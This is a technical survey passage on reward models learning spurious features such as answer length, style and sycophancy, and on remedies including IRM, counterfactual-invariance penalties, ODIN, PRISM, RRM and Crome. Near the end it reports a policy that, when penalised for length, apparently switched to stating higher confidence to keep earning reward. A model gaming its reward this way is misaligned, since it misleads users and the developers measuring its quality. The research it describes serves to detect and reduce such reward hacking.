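*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) treats three data sets of questions about images as environments. The relation between length and the label differs in each. The chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of pairs in RLHF-V, 59.8% in VLFeedback and 31.5% in POVID.

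Reward models trained on one of the three data sets averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the same data set and 68.1% on pairs from the other two. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy on pairs from the same data set by only 1.2 points, so patterns in the text were almost enough to predict the labels. Length explained little of this, since the text-only models did nearly as well on test sets balanced for length.

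Li and colleagues assume that the data sets satisfy Ahuja and colleagues' condition because they all aim for faithful and helpful answers. This is plausible, but the annotation methods also differ, so part of the 23-point gap could reflect different standards. There is separate evidence that shortcuts matter. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary reward models were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on pairs it got right.

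Using query topics as environments has a different problem. Suppose the preferred answers are longer for history questions and shorter for coding questions. IRM compares predictions only where the same features occur in more than one environment. A representation that includes both topic and length satisfies IRM's constraint, because the coding environment contains no history questions that could contradict the rule for history. IRM therefore can't distinguish a real need for longer answers to history questions from a pattern that merely happens to occur in the history data.

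### When ordinary training is already invariant

Labellers read the answers before they choose. If the query and answers contain everything that affects the choice, changing the generator changes which texts appear but not how labellers respond to a given text:

P(L | Q, A1, A2) is the same in every environment.

Statisticians call this covariate shift. It is the special case of the invariance condition in which Φ* leaves the input unchanged. With unlimited and varied data, and a model flexible enough to represent this probability, ERM learns it and is therefore optimal in every environment, so IRM cannot improve on ERM.

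Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM has no clear advantage with limited data either. Let B be the largest possible loss, H the number of candidate predictors, and δ the acceptable probability of failure. To get within ν of the lowest achievable loss, it is enough to have

ERM: (8B²/ν²) × ln(2H/δ) examples

IRM: (8B²/ν²) × ln(4H/δ) examples,

provided that H is large. For a million candidates and δ = 5%, the requirement for IRM is about 4% higher.

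ERM is invariant here in that it predicts the label correctly in every environment. It still learns any preference the labellers have for longer answers, and IRM's objective does not penalise that preference.

### Where IRM can still help

IRM has an advantage only if the probability of a label given the text differs between environments. Ahuja and colleagues study two ways this can happen.

One hidden confounder is users' aims, which shape both what they ask and what they prefer. Another would be the model's name, on a website that shows it to voters beside each answer. If voters favour a famous model that uses many emojis, emojis will predict votes even between equally good answers. This correlation would disappear on a site that hides the names, so IRM could learn from comparing the two sites.

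The other case is a spurious feature that is an effect of the label. Ordinary labelling rules this out because the text is written before it is labelled, but synthetic data can reverse the order. POVID made rejected answers by inserting errors into standard ones, so their label was fixed before they were written. The inserted errors often came with descriptions unrelated to the query, which revealed the label. A reward model trained on POVID was 100% accurate on new POVID pairs, but its accuracy on other data fell as low as 47.8%. Crome's edited pairs also have labels fixed before the edited answer exists, so they could contain similar clues.

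Filtering after labelling can have the same effect. Suppose that when one answer is longer but worse, labellers choose it 20% of the time. If a developer keeps 90% of the pairs in which the longer answer won and 10% of the rest, labellers will appear to choose it 69% of the time in the filtered data.

Ahuja and colleagues tested these cases with four versions of Colored MNIST. The table gives the error in the test environment after training on 60,000 images.

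| Why colour correlates with the label | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of images | 8.2% | 9.6% |
| Hidden confounder | 67.6% | 44.9% |
| Colour is an effect of the label | 72.0% | 32.8% |
| Mixture of the last two | 59.7% | 32.8% |

In the first row, the digit determines the label exactly, so selecting images cannot change any image's label. This row is therefore a case of covariate shift. People's choices between answers are less predictable, which is why filtering changed the probability in the example above.

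IRM did better in the other rows, and Ahuja and colleagues chose its penalty strength using only data from the training environments. But 44.9% is not much better than guessing, and with 5,000 images IRM was within two points of ERM in all three cases. Their guarantee, like the original linear theorem, requires more environments as the input gets larger.

### Pairs that nobody compared

ERM can fail in practice even under covariate shift. In the first row of the table, its error was 47.3% with 1,000 images because it still relied heavily on colour. It needed enough images with the unusual combinations of digit and colour to learn that colour didn't matter.

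IRM cannot make up for combinations missing from the data. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, one environment contains photographs of birds and another contains sketches. If the two kinds of picture share no features even under the ideal representation, IRM has nothing to compare. They suggest this is one reason IRM did no better than ERM in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine the same limitation for reward models. They show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

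the average, over the compared pairs, of KL(actual choice probabilities, predicted choice probabilities).

Training therefore recovers the actual probabilities only for the kinds of pairs in the data, and only if the Bradley–Terry formula can represent them. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. A reward model trained on only the first two comparisons fits them perfectly and predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. If all three comparisons are equally common in training, the best fit is 64% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 76% for A over C. Adding the third comparison lowers the prediction for A over B from 80% to 64%, even though the labellers' preferences are the same.

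The model fitted by ERM can change between environments even when the labellers' behaviour doesn't. If the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong, a new generator changes the best fit by changing which pairs labellers compare. In a simulation with about 131,000 comparisons, Pukdee and colleagues found an average error of 2.8 percentage points in the predicted probabilities when the formula was right and 6.6 points when it was wrong.

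They also propose a measure of overlap called connectivity. For the two candidate reward models that are hardest to tell apart, it is their squared disagreement on the training pairs divided by the variance of their disagreement on the test answers. A value near zero means that two reward models can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still score the test answers differently. Connectivity would be zero for the earlier set of 100 pairs, where the longer answer was always the more accurate one, if the test set included other combinations of length and accuracy.

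To measure it on real data, they trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 82.2% |

The two data sets with the lowest connectivity gave the lowest accuracy, but the rankings by connectivity and accuracy do not match exactly. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's higher accuracy than SHP's to larger differences between the scores of its answers, but four data sets are too few to test that explanation. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of overlap from the effect of differences between labellers, because a single reward model relabelled the test set while the training labels came from many sources.

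### Groups inferred from the data

Few studies have tried to apply these ideas to learning from preferences. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give a practical reason, which is that preference data rarely have annotations of spurious attributes. Strictly speaking, IRM needs only environment labels, and these are easier to get. (Ye and colleagues' own method does use "groups", but in the algebraic sense of transformations that one can apply to an answer.)

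Some methods infer the environments without environment labels, relying instead on an assumption about how the data vary. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes one such method, ZIN, which learns how to assign weights to environments. ZIN assumes that the training environments are mixtures of a few basic ones that are linearly independent.

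How the data is split also matters. In the earlier 100 pairs, labellers chose the more accurate answer 80% of the time and length had no effect. If a developer splits those pairs by whether the longer answer won, the more accurate answer wins 72 of the 74 pairs where it did (97%) and 8 of the 26 where it did not (31%). Accuracy's effect now looks unstable, but only because the developer used the labellers' choices to split the data.

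Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, used inferred groups to train a policy. They wanted groups that could change during training, since the policy's answers change too. A classifier assigns answers to two groups so as to make the groups' average returns as different as possible. The policy then maximises

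average return − β × variance of the average return between groups.

A second change reduces the usual KL penalty for answers that probably belong to the weaker group, so the policy can move further from the reference model on difficult queries.

Human judges compared answers from the new policy with answers from standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. On harmful queries, they preferred the new policy's answers in 38.7% of comparisons and the standard policy's in 25.8%. For summaries, the figures were 37.1% and 20.2%. The groups seem to account for much of the gain. In a separate comparison on harmful queries, judged by GPT-4, the full method won 40.4% and lost 25.9%, while a version without the group penalty won 31.1% and lost 30.1%.

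This is good evidence for focusing more on difficult queries, but weak evidence about spurious attributes. The groups differed in how much reward the policy earned, but not necessarily in how length or style related to quality. The reward model also stayed fixed. If it overvalued length in both groups, a policy that padded every answer could earn equal returns in both and incur no penalty.

Li and colleagues did change the reward model's training, without a penalty on differences between groups. They train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and weight each pair by

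text-only loss / (text-only loss + main loss).

If the losses are 1.2 and 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.8, while a pair on which the text-only model has a low loss gets much less. Average accuracy on the other data sets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on familiar data fell by only 1.2 points. The new reward models were also better at choosing among 64 answers. On the MM-Vet benchmark, answers scored 43.4 without selection, 39.9 when an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V selected them, and 44.5 when the reweighted one did.

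This method relies on knowing that the image should matter. With text-only data, a developer could hide the query from the second model. But that would also reduce the weight of pairs in which one answer is bad regardless of the query, such as an answer that insults the reader.

### Different wordings of the same request

A developer can also create environments by rewording a request. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the same underlying request into several formats. Software can reliably score some of these formats, such as multiple-choice questions. Open-ended formats, including prompts designed to trick the model into giving harmful help, need a language model as judge.

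They first tried V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalises the variance of the average loss across environments. The difficulty is that making the better environment worse also reduces the variance. If a policy succeeds on 95% of multiple-choice questions and 60% of open-ended ones, the penalty disappears when both are at 60%. Wang and colleagues' alternative treats the reliable format as a fixed anchor:

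penalty = sum over open-ended formats of (loss in that format − loss in the anchor format)².

The training algorithm treats the anchor's loss as a constant when it computes the gradient of this penalty, so the penalty doesn't directly push the policy to do worse on the anchor. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter model handled every version of a request correctly.

| Training | Safety | Moral choices | Mathematics |
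|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.2% | 34.3% | 64.6% |
| Variance penalty | 35.4% | 7.2% | 60.7% |
| Anchored penalty | 84.6% | 59.9% | 63.7% |

On requests built with different models and procedures, the average over the three subjects rose from 23.1% without a penalty to 56.5% with the anchored penalty. According to Wang and colleagues, the effects in mathematics are small because software can check most of the answers there, so the formats hardly differ in reliability.

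Requiring equal average losses is cruder than IRM's constraint. A policy could interpret a request equally well in both formats and still score lower on the open-ended one, because writing a full answer is harder than picking an option. The anchored penalty also lowers the probability of open-ended answers when they score better than the anchor. This helps if the judge's scores are too high, but it penalises real improvement if they are accurate.

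## Penalising dependence on a known spurious attribute

Comparing environments or formats helps when a developer doesn't know which attribute is misleading. If the developer already suspects length and can count words, one data set is enough, because training can penalise any relation between the scores and length. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out which relation such a penalty should measure.

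### Counterfactual invariance

Let Z be the spurious attribute, X the text and f(X) the prediction. Write X(z) for the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This condition applies to individual texts. If Z is length, a 300-word answer must get the same score as the 100-word answer the same writer would otherwise have written.

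Veitch and colleagues divide the text into a part that Z does not influence, a part that does not influence the label, and a remainder that Z influences and that influences the label. A predictor is invariant exactly when it uses only the part Z does not influence. Data sets don't mark this part or contain the counterfactual texts, but a causal graph implies an independence that can be tested on ordinary data.

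### Which independence to check

Write V for the part of the text that Z does not influence, Y for the label, and U for a hidden confounder of label and attribute. If people read a text and then label it, the text causes the label:

V → Y ← U → Z

Y is a collider on this path and blocks it, so V is independent of Z. An invariant predictor uses only V, so its output must also be independent of Z.

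A film reviewer who has already settled on a star rating writes a text to match it. In that case the label causes the text:

V ← Y ← U → Z

This path is open unless we condition on Y. An invariant predictor's output is therefore independent of Z among texts with the same label, but usually not in the data as a whole.

| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|
| Text causes label, confounder links Z and label | f(X) independent of Z |
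| Text causes label, selection links Z and label | f(X) independent of Z given the label |
| Label causes text | f(X) independent of Z given the label |

The middle row also requires that V and Z together contain all the information in the text about the label, and that Z and the label have no confounder.

Ordinary preference data belong in the first row, because labellers read the answers before choosing. Data that a developer filtered after labelling may belong in the second. POVID, which inserts errors, belongs in the third.

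### How the wrong penalty does harm

In the earlier example where an answer wins if it is accurate, long or both, accuracy is unrelated to length overall but more common among the short winners than the long ones. A penalty on dependence between score and length given the label would therefore penalise a score that measures only accuracy. Adding half a point to every long answer would make the average scores of long and short winners equal, so the penalty would encourage the bias towards length that it was meant to remove.

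Penalising all dependence between a classifier's predictions and a spurious attribute is a mistake when the attribute is correlated with the true label. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative film reviews, and 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones concern comedies. A perfect sentiment classifier then calls 80% of the comedy reviews positive and 20% of the others. To reduce the penalty, the classifier has to discard information about sentiment or score reviews lower because they concern comedies.

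Veitch and colleagues saw such effects in tests with BERT, a language model. One test predicted whether a product was tagged as clothing from the text of its review, with the reviewer's sentiment as Z. The product shapes the review, so the penalty should be conditional on the label. Applying the penalty overall instead made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. In another test, they planted a cue by altering the words "the" and "a", then reversed it. With the matching penalty, 1.4% of predictions changed, compared with 2.8% for the best model trained with the other penalty.

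### What independence leaves open

Satisfying the right independence condition is necessary for counterfactual invariance but does not guarantee it. According to *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), no set of independence conditions bounds how often a prediction would change if Z changed.

For example, suppose half of all queries concern coding and half concern history, and short answers are equally common for both. A reward model gives high scores to short answers about coding and long answers about history, and low scores to the rest. Half of the short answers and half of the long ones score highly, so the score is statistically independent of length, even though switching any answer between short and long would reverse its score.

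Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all causal models whose variables have finitely many values, the only invariant predictors are functions of variables that Z does not influence. If Z influences every variable, only a constant predictor is invariant. Veitch and colleagues had already called the gap a fundamental restriction of observational data. Their case for the penalty rests on experiments in which the matching version made predictions less sensitive to edits.

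### Maximum mean discrepancy

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply this approach to reward models. Their graph has an arrow from the spurious attribute to the label. They consider it very hard to produce a half-length counterpart of an existing answer, so they enforce independence from the attribute instead.

To do so they need a measure of how much the scores of, say, short and long answers differ. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the score and keeps the largest squared difference:

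MMD(P, P′) = maximum over functions g of (average of g under P − average of g under P′)².

A kernel, which measures the similarity of two scores, determines which functions g are allowed. In the standard version, the result equals

average similarity within P + average similarity within P′ − 2 × average similarity between P and P′.

Suppose every short answer scores 1, while half of the long ones score 0 and half score 2. The averages are equal, and score and length have zero correlation. But with the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the MMD between the two score distributions is 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.35. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

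Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort answers into bins and compare every pair of bins. The loss is

average of −log sigmoid(r(Q, chosen) − r(Q, rejected)) + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other).

This is the unconditional version. They also try a conditional version, which compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected answers only with other rejected answers, but their derivation supports only the unconditional version.

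### Tests on four biases

Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a policy based on Llama-3 8B. In the sycophancy experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer otherwise. They sampled 50 answers to each test query. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of queries after ordinary training, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

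Veitch and colleagues' theorem explains this ranking. The phrase was added according to the label, so 80% of the answers with the phrase were chosen, compared with 20% of those without it. A score for correctness alone therefore violates overall independence but satisfies independence given the label. The test provides little evidence about flattery, though, because the user suggests the correct answer in every query, so the phrase is true.

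For concept bias, they edited three sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The policy had to classify each review as positive or negative. The table averages the results over three concepts per data set. Bias is the average size of the shift towards one label when the concept is present, and accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept.

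| Reviews | Measure | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Yelp | Accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| IMDB | Bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| Amazon shoes | Bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Amazon shoes | Accuracy | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most, possibly because both answers in a pair concern the same review. A reward model could score "positive" at 1 and "negative" at −1 whenever a review mentions food, and do the reverse otherwise. Half the answers in each group would then score 1 and half −1, so the unconditional penalty would be zero even though the scores don't depend on sentiment. The conditional penalty detects the problem as long as some food reviews are negative.

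Its low bias on IMDB is less impressive because its accuracy there fell close to chance, and a model that is nearly guessing can show little bias. Lamparth and colleagues think a failed training run could also explain the drop in accuracy.

In their discrimination experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on 35,567 samples that mention demographic terms. One test question asks whether a patient of a given age, race and gender should have priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of these attributes on decisions was 0.121 after ordinary training, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But where the questions only implied the patient's gender, its effect rose from 0.181 to 0.264 with the conditional penalty.

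For length, each policy's win rate was plotted against the length of its answers. Both versions did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. A larger λ also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. That shows a weaker preference for length, but an overcorrected model would also rank shorter answers higher.

### Separate heads for quality and length

An earlier design, from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Their sum has to predict the labellers' choices. An added loss pushes the outputs apart:

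|correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length).

Another term keeps the weights of the two outputs orthogonal. After training, the developer discards the length output and optimises the policy against the quality output alone. The length output is meant to absorb the labellers' preference for long answers and keep it out of the quality output.

On human comparisons from OpenAssistant, the rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. GPT-4 rated policies trained against the quality output higher than other policies with answers of similar length, except at the shortest lengths. Eight students who compared answers also preferred those from the policies trained against the quality output.

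Splitting the accuracy by length gives a less favourable picture.

| Reward model | Accuracy, chosen answer longer | Accuracy, rejected answer longer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The chosen answer was longer in 66% of the test pairs. This implies that ODIN's quality output scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, against 78% for the ordinary model. Most of the preference for longer answers within pairs therefore remained, although the correlation with length almost vanished across the whole data set. Some of that preference may be justified, but the near-zero correlation doesn't show that the quality output is unaffected by length.

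Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested a method that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Over five reward models, the average size of the overall correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same query, all four of the newer models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three had a stronger length correlation than before. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same query, so the within-query correlation is the one that matters there.

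### Several attributes at once

Ye and colleagues extend the idea to a list of attributes with a method called PRISM. It uses a kernel K that is close to 1 if two answers are alike in the listed attributes and close to 0 if they are very different. The loss is

average of −log sigmoid(r(Q, chosen) − r(Q, rejected) − λ₁K) + λ₂ × sum over attributes of correlation(score, attribute)².

Subtracting λ₁K pushes the scores of two answers further apart when the answers are similar in length, tone and so on. Such pairs are informative because those attributes cannot explain the labeller's choice. But the effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. For a pair with a score gap of 1, the subtraction increases the pair's influence on training by at most about 7%. The correlation penalty probably has a larger effect.

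Ye and colleagues prove their approximation results for a kernel that averages over transformations such as lengthening an answer, so these transformations don't change its value. The kernel they use in training measures similarity in length directly, so its value changes when one answer gets longer, and the results do not automatically apply to it.

PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the best alternative tested and 83.6% for ordinary training on the same base model. On RM-Bench, which includes pairs that differ in style, it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for the runner-up, and its scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduced the length correlation on RM-Bench only from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest among the methods it tested.

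But PRISM was right on only 46.9% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the rejected answer has the more attractive style, compared with 90.6% of the easy ones. As with ODIN, style strongly influences individual comparisons even though the correlation is near zero.

### When complete answers are longer

Like CARD, all these penalties can discard information about quality when the attribute is correlated with quality. Suppose quality depends only on completeness, and 200 answers divide as follows.

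| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | 80 | 20 |
| **Incomplete** | 20 | 80 |

A reward model that identifies complete answers perfectly gives a high score to 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones. If padding an answer does not change its completeness, this model is counterfactually invariant to length. But its scores are not independent of length, so the penalty applies to it.

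A strong enough penalty forces the scores to have the same distribution at both lengths. The most accurate way to achieve this is to grade on a curve, separately for long and short answers:

| Score | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 complete | 20 complete |
| 2 | 60 complete | 60 incomplete |
| 1 | 20 incomplete | 20 incomplete |

Sixty complete answers now tie with sixty incomplete ones. If a coin toss breaks ties, the reward model ranks a complete answer above an incomplete one 82% of the time, down from 100%. Ranking by word count alone would achieve 80%, so full independence has removed nearly all the advantage of recognising completeness.

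Conditioning on the label doesn't solve the problem, because a chosen answer may still be incomplete. If labellers compare random pairs of these answers and choose the more complete one, choosing at random when they are equally complete, 92% of the long chosen answers are complete but only 43% of the short chosen ones. The perfect reward model would therefore violate the conditional version too.

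In this example, independence is a stricter requirement than counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure throws away too much if the part of the text that Z does not influence still correlates with Z. Invariance can also be too strict. In one of their examples, enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the extra detail, even if detail is helpful in every environment.

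Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence of this drawback in practice. In one comparison, ODIN's design and a training set balanced for length each lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on queries for which annotators favoured the longer answer.

The penalty doesn't have to enforce complete independence, since a moderate λ leaves some of the correlation in place. ODIN lost less than a point of accuracy in its original test. But choosing λ well requires knowing how much of the correlation is legitimate, which can't be determined from preference data alone.

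A better approach is to let the role of length depend on the query. ALBM, a later method that Lamparth and colleagues describe, keeps ODIN's length output and learns how much weight to give it for each query. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and an ordinarily trained policy's in 28%, although the ALBM policy's answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261). These results come from a single training run, but the design fits the earlier examples, in which the same feature helps on one query and hurts on another.

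### Attributes that nobody named

A penalty on length does not reduce a reward model's dependence on emojis. Liu and colleagues describe ODIN as a special case of their graph, with length as the only artefact, and point out that some artefacts are unobservable. Penalising more attributes helps only with those attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects biases without retraining, but it still needs counts of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. PRISM can use a language model to rate attributes that are hard to count. These include helpfulness as well as sycophancy, which is odd because a reward model's scores should correlate with helpfulness.

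Removing one bias may strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter policy with a reward that subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy.

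Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the policy had switched from length to confidence as a way to earn reward. This is plausible because some reward models favour confident wording, but shorter answers may also have left less room to work out the facts. Either way, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. Srivastava and colleagues avoid having to list spurious attributes by asking their oracle for the causal ones.

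## Training on rewritten answers and swapped questions

In 2019 Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton popularised counterfactually augmented data. They had people edit texts such as film reviews just enough to change the correct label. Training on both versions makes a classifier less likely to rely on words that merely accompany a label. Kim and colleagues have since applied the approach to reward models.

Editing an answer approximates an intervention on the causal graph. The editor sets one attribute, such as accuracy, and tries to leave the others unchanged. A developer can also keep both answers and replace the query, which changes how good the answers are without changing their text. Both methods produce pairs with combinations of attributes that the preference data lack. But no labeller has compared these pairs, so the developer has to supply the labels.

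### Shuffling answers across queries

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, creates new training pairs without rewriting anything. For each query, it draws two other records from the data at random, which gives two answers written for this query and four written for other queries. These six answers form 15 pairs, and a simple rule labels the 14 new ones.

| Pair | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers written for this query | 1 | The labeller's choice |
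| One written for this query, one for another | 8 | The on-topic answer wins |
| Both written for other queries | 6 | Tie |

The rule for the eight mixed pairs assumes that even a rejected answer is an acceptable reply to its own query, since a language model usually wrote it for that query. This assumption can fail in safety data. If a user asks how to build a weapon and the on-topic answer explains how, a refusal written for another query would be the better reply, but the rule labels it the worse one.

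In the mixed pairs, an answer wins under its own query and loses under another, whether or not labellers originally chose it. Any given length, layout or stock phrase is therefore equally common among winners and losers. In Liu and colleagues' data, the longer answer won about 60% of the original pairs. Adding eight mixed pairs for each original pair would lower that share to about 51%.

Most of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much. Liu and colleagues therefore first trained an ordinary reward model and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability differed from the assigned one by at least 0.2, with ties assigned 0.5. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, so they kept about a third of the pairs they checked.

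The filter upsets the balance between winners and losers. An ordinary reward model that favours length is most likely to go wrong when the on-topic answer is short and the off-topic one is long, so the filter keeps those pairs. In the final training data, the winners were on average shorter than the losers. Part of RRM's effect on length may therefore come from a new correlation that offsets the old one.

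### Labels assigned by rule

Liu and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 states that if a reward model trains on the original and new pairs together, the artefact has no causal effect on the label. They argue by contradiction. If the artefact did have an effect, it would not be independent of the label given the two answers, or given the contextual signal, which would conflict with how they built the new pairs.

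The new labels depend only on which query each answer was written for, so length has no effect on them, however strongly people prefer long answers. The original pairs also remain in the training set. If labellers chose the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time, length still predicts those labels when the contextual signal is held fixed. The other independence, which is conditional on both answers, can't support the argument either, because it holds with or without an arrow from artefact to label.

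The proposition also involves an inference from a property of the data to a property of the trained model. But a model can rely on length even when length has no effect on the label, as the earlier simulation with a noisy measure of content showed.

The ties can still shrink a bias, though they don't remove it. Suppose a reward model adds a fixed amount to the score of the longer answer, and the two answers in every pair differ in length but not in quality. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, the best-fitting amount is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With six ties for every original pair, each counted as half a win, the longer answer wins (0.6 + 6 × 0.5)/7, or 51.4%, and the amount falls to 0.06. This calculation leaves out the mixed pairs, which have little influence if relevance alone already decides them, and assumes that the model must add the same amount whether or not the answers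 are on topic.

Liu and colleagues planted a bias by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers in training. To test for it, they added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of the drafts and used each reward model to select the best of 8 or 64. A reward model with no preference for the phrase would select it about as often as it occurred. RRM selected it less often than the ordinary model did, which is evidence that the bias shrank.

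### Crome's pipeline

Srivastava and colleagues use both rewriting and query changes in Crome. The oracle (Gemini-2.0-Flash in the main experiments) lists five causal attributes for a query, then edits the answers one attribute at a time. It makes the chosen answer worse on each attribute and the rejected answer better on each, which gives ten new pairs. The chosen answer is preferred to each of its degraded copies, and each improved copy is preferred to the original rejected answer.

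For example, the oracle made the global-warming answer less accurate by writing that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that the two causes were the same. It left the table and its headings unchanged.

The next step attaches pairs of answers, original or edited, to an unrelated query and labels each pair a "tie". In one example, two answers about the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century comedy, appear under a question about two standards for serial cables. Neither answer helps with that question, so the reward model should score them equally. This step adds roughly ten pairs for each original pair.

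A verification step and a filter then reduce the data from 21 times its original size to about 3.5 times. The filter follows RRM's and uses the same threshold of 0.2. A baseline reward model, trained only on the original data, scores each new pair. A pair with a winner stays only if the baseline gives the correct answer a probability below 80%, and a tie stays only if the baseline gives one answer a probability above 70%. Generating about 600,000 answers cost roughly $120, compared with about $300 to train a reward model.

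Filtering out pairs that the baseline already gets right saves computation, but it also increases the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the edited pairs have the wrong label because the edit failed, and the baseline confidently disagrees with all of these labels. If it confidently agrees with 85% of the correct labels, filtering raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 26%, so the verification step has to be accurate.

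Write Δ for the difference between two answers' scores, with the winner first if there is one. Training minimises

sum over pairs with a winner of −log sigmoid(Δ)

\+ λ × sum over tie pairs of −½[log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)].

The first sum is the usual Bradley–Terry loss over original and edited pairs. The second treats a tie as half a win for each answer. For one pair, it is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so minimizing it brings the scores of tied answers closer. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

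Both the 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper have a minus sign before the tie term. With that sign, minimising the loss would reward differences between tied answers without limit. According to the surrounding text, the term should bring Δ close to zero, so the sign is almost certainly a misprint.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, use two older statistical models that give a tie its own probability instead of counting it as half a win for each side. In translation and summarisation, this let them add tied pairs to the training data without the loss of performance that the same pairs caused under the standard method.

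### What an edit drags along

Making an answer more complete usually makes it longer, and removing content makes it shorter. The longer answer is then the preferred one in both kinds of edited pair, so training on these pairs can strengthen a bias towards length. Traces of the oracle's own style are less of a problem, because the rewritten answer is preferred when the edit is an upgrade and rejected when it is a degradation. As long as the filter keeps similar numbers of each, the pairs don't favour that style on average.

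The unrelated queries are meant to cancel the effects of other changes that accompany an edit. Suppose the score difference between a complete answer and an incomplete one is x + y, where x comes from completeness and y from length. Under the right query, the label implies only that x + y is positive. Under an unrelated query, completeness adds nothing to the score, so the tie label implies that y = 0 and the whole difference under the right query must come from x.

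This solves the problem of the earlier 100 pairs, in which accuracy and length always went together. It needs no labels for mixed pairs, but it assumes that length has the same effect on the score under both queries. Srivastava and colleagues also give a recovery theorem for Crome, but it applies to idealised edits, not to these ties.

### Five training sets compared

Srivastava and colleagues compared the unrelated-query ties with two kinds that keep the original query. For a paraphrase tie, a language model rewords an answer, and the two versions count as equal. For a causally aligned tie, the model rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one in qualities such as accuracy and completeness, but keeps the rejected answer's style. Both kinds depend on how well the model rewrites. A paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and Srivastava and colleagues found that the causal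 alignment was imperfect.

The table shows the gain over RRM in percentage points. RewardBench is a standard set of answer pairs, and reWordBench alters those pairs in ways that should preserve their meaning, such as by paraphrasing them or adding typos.

| Ties added to the edited pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated query | +5.4 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | +9.9 |
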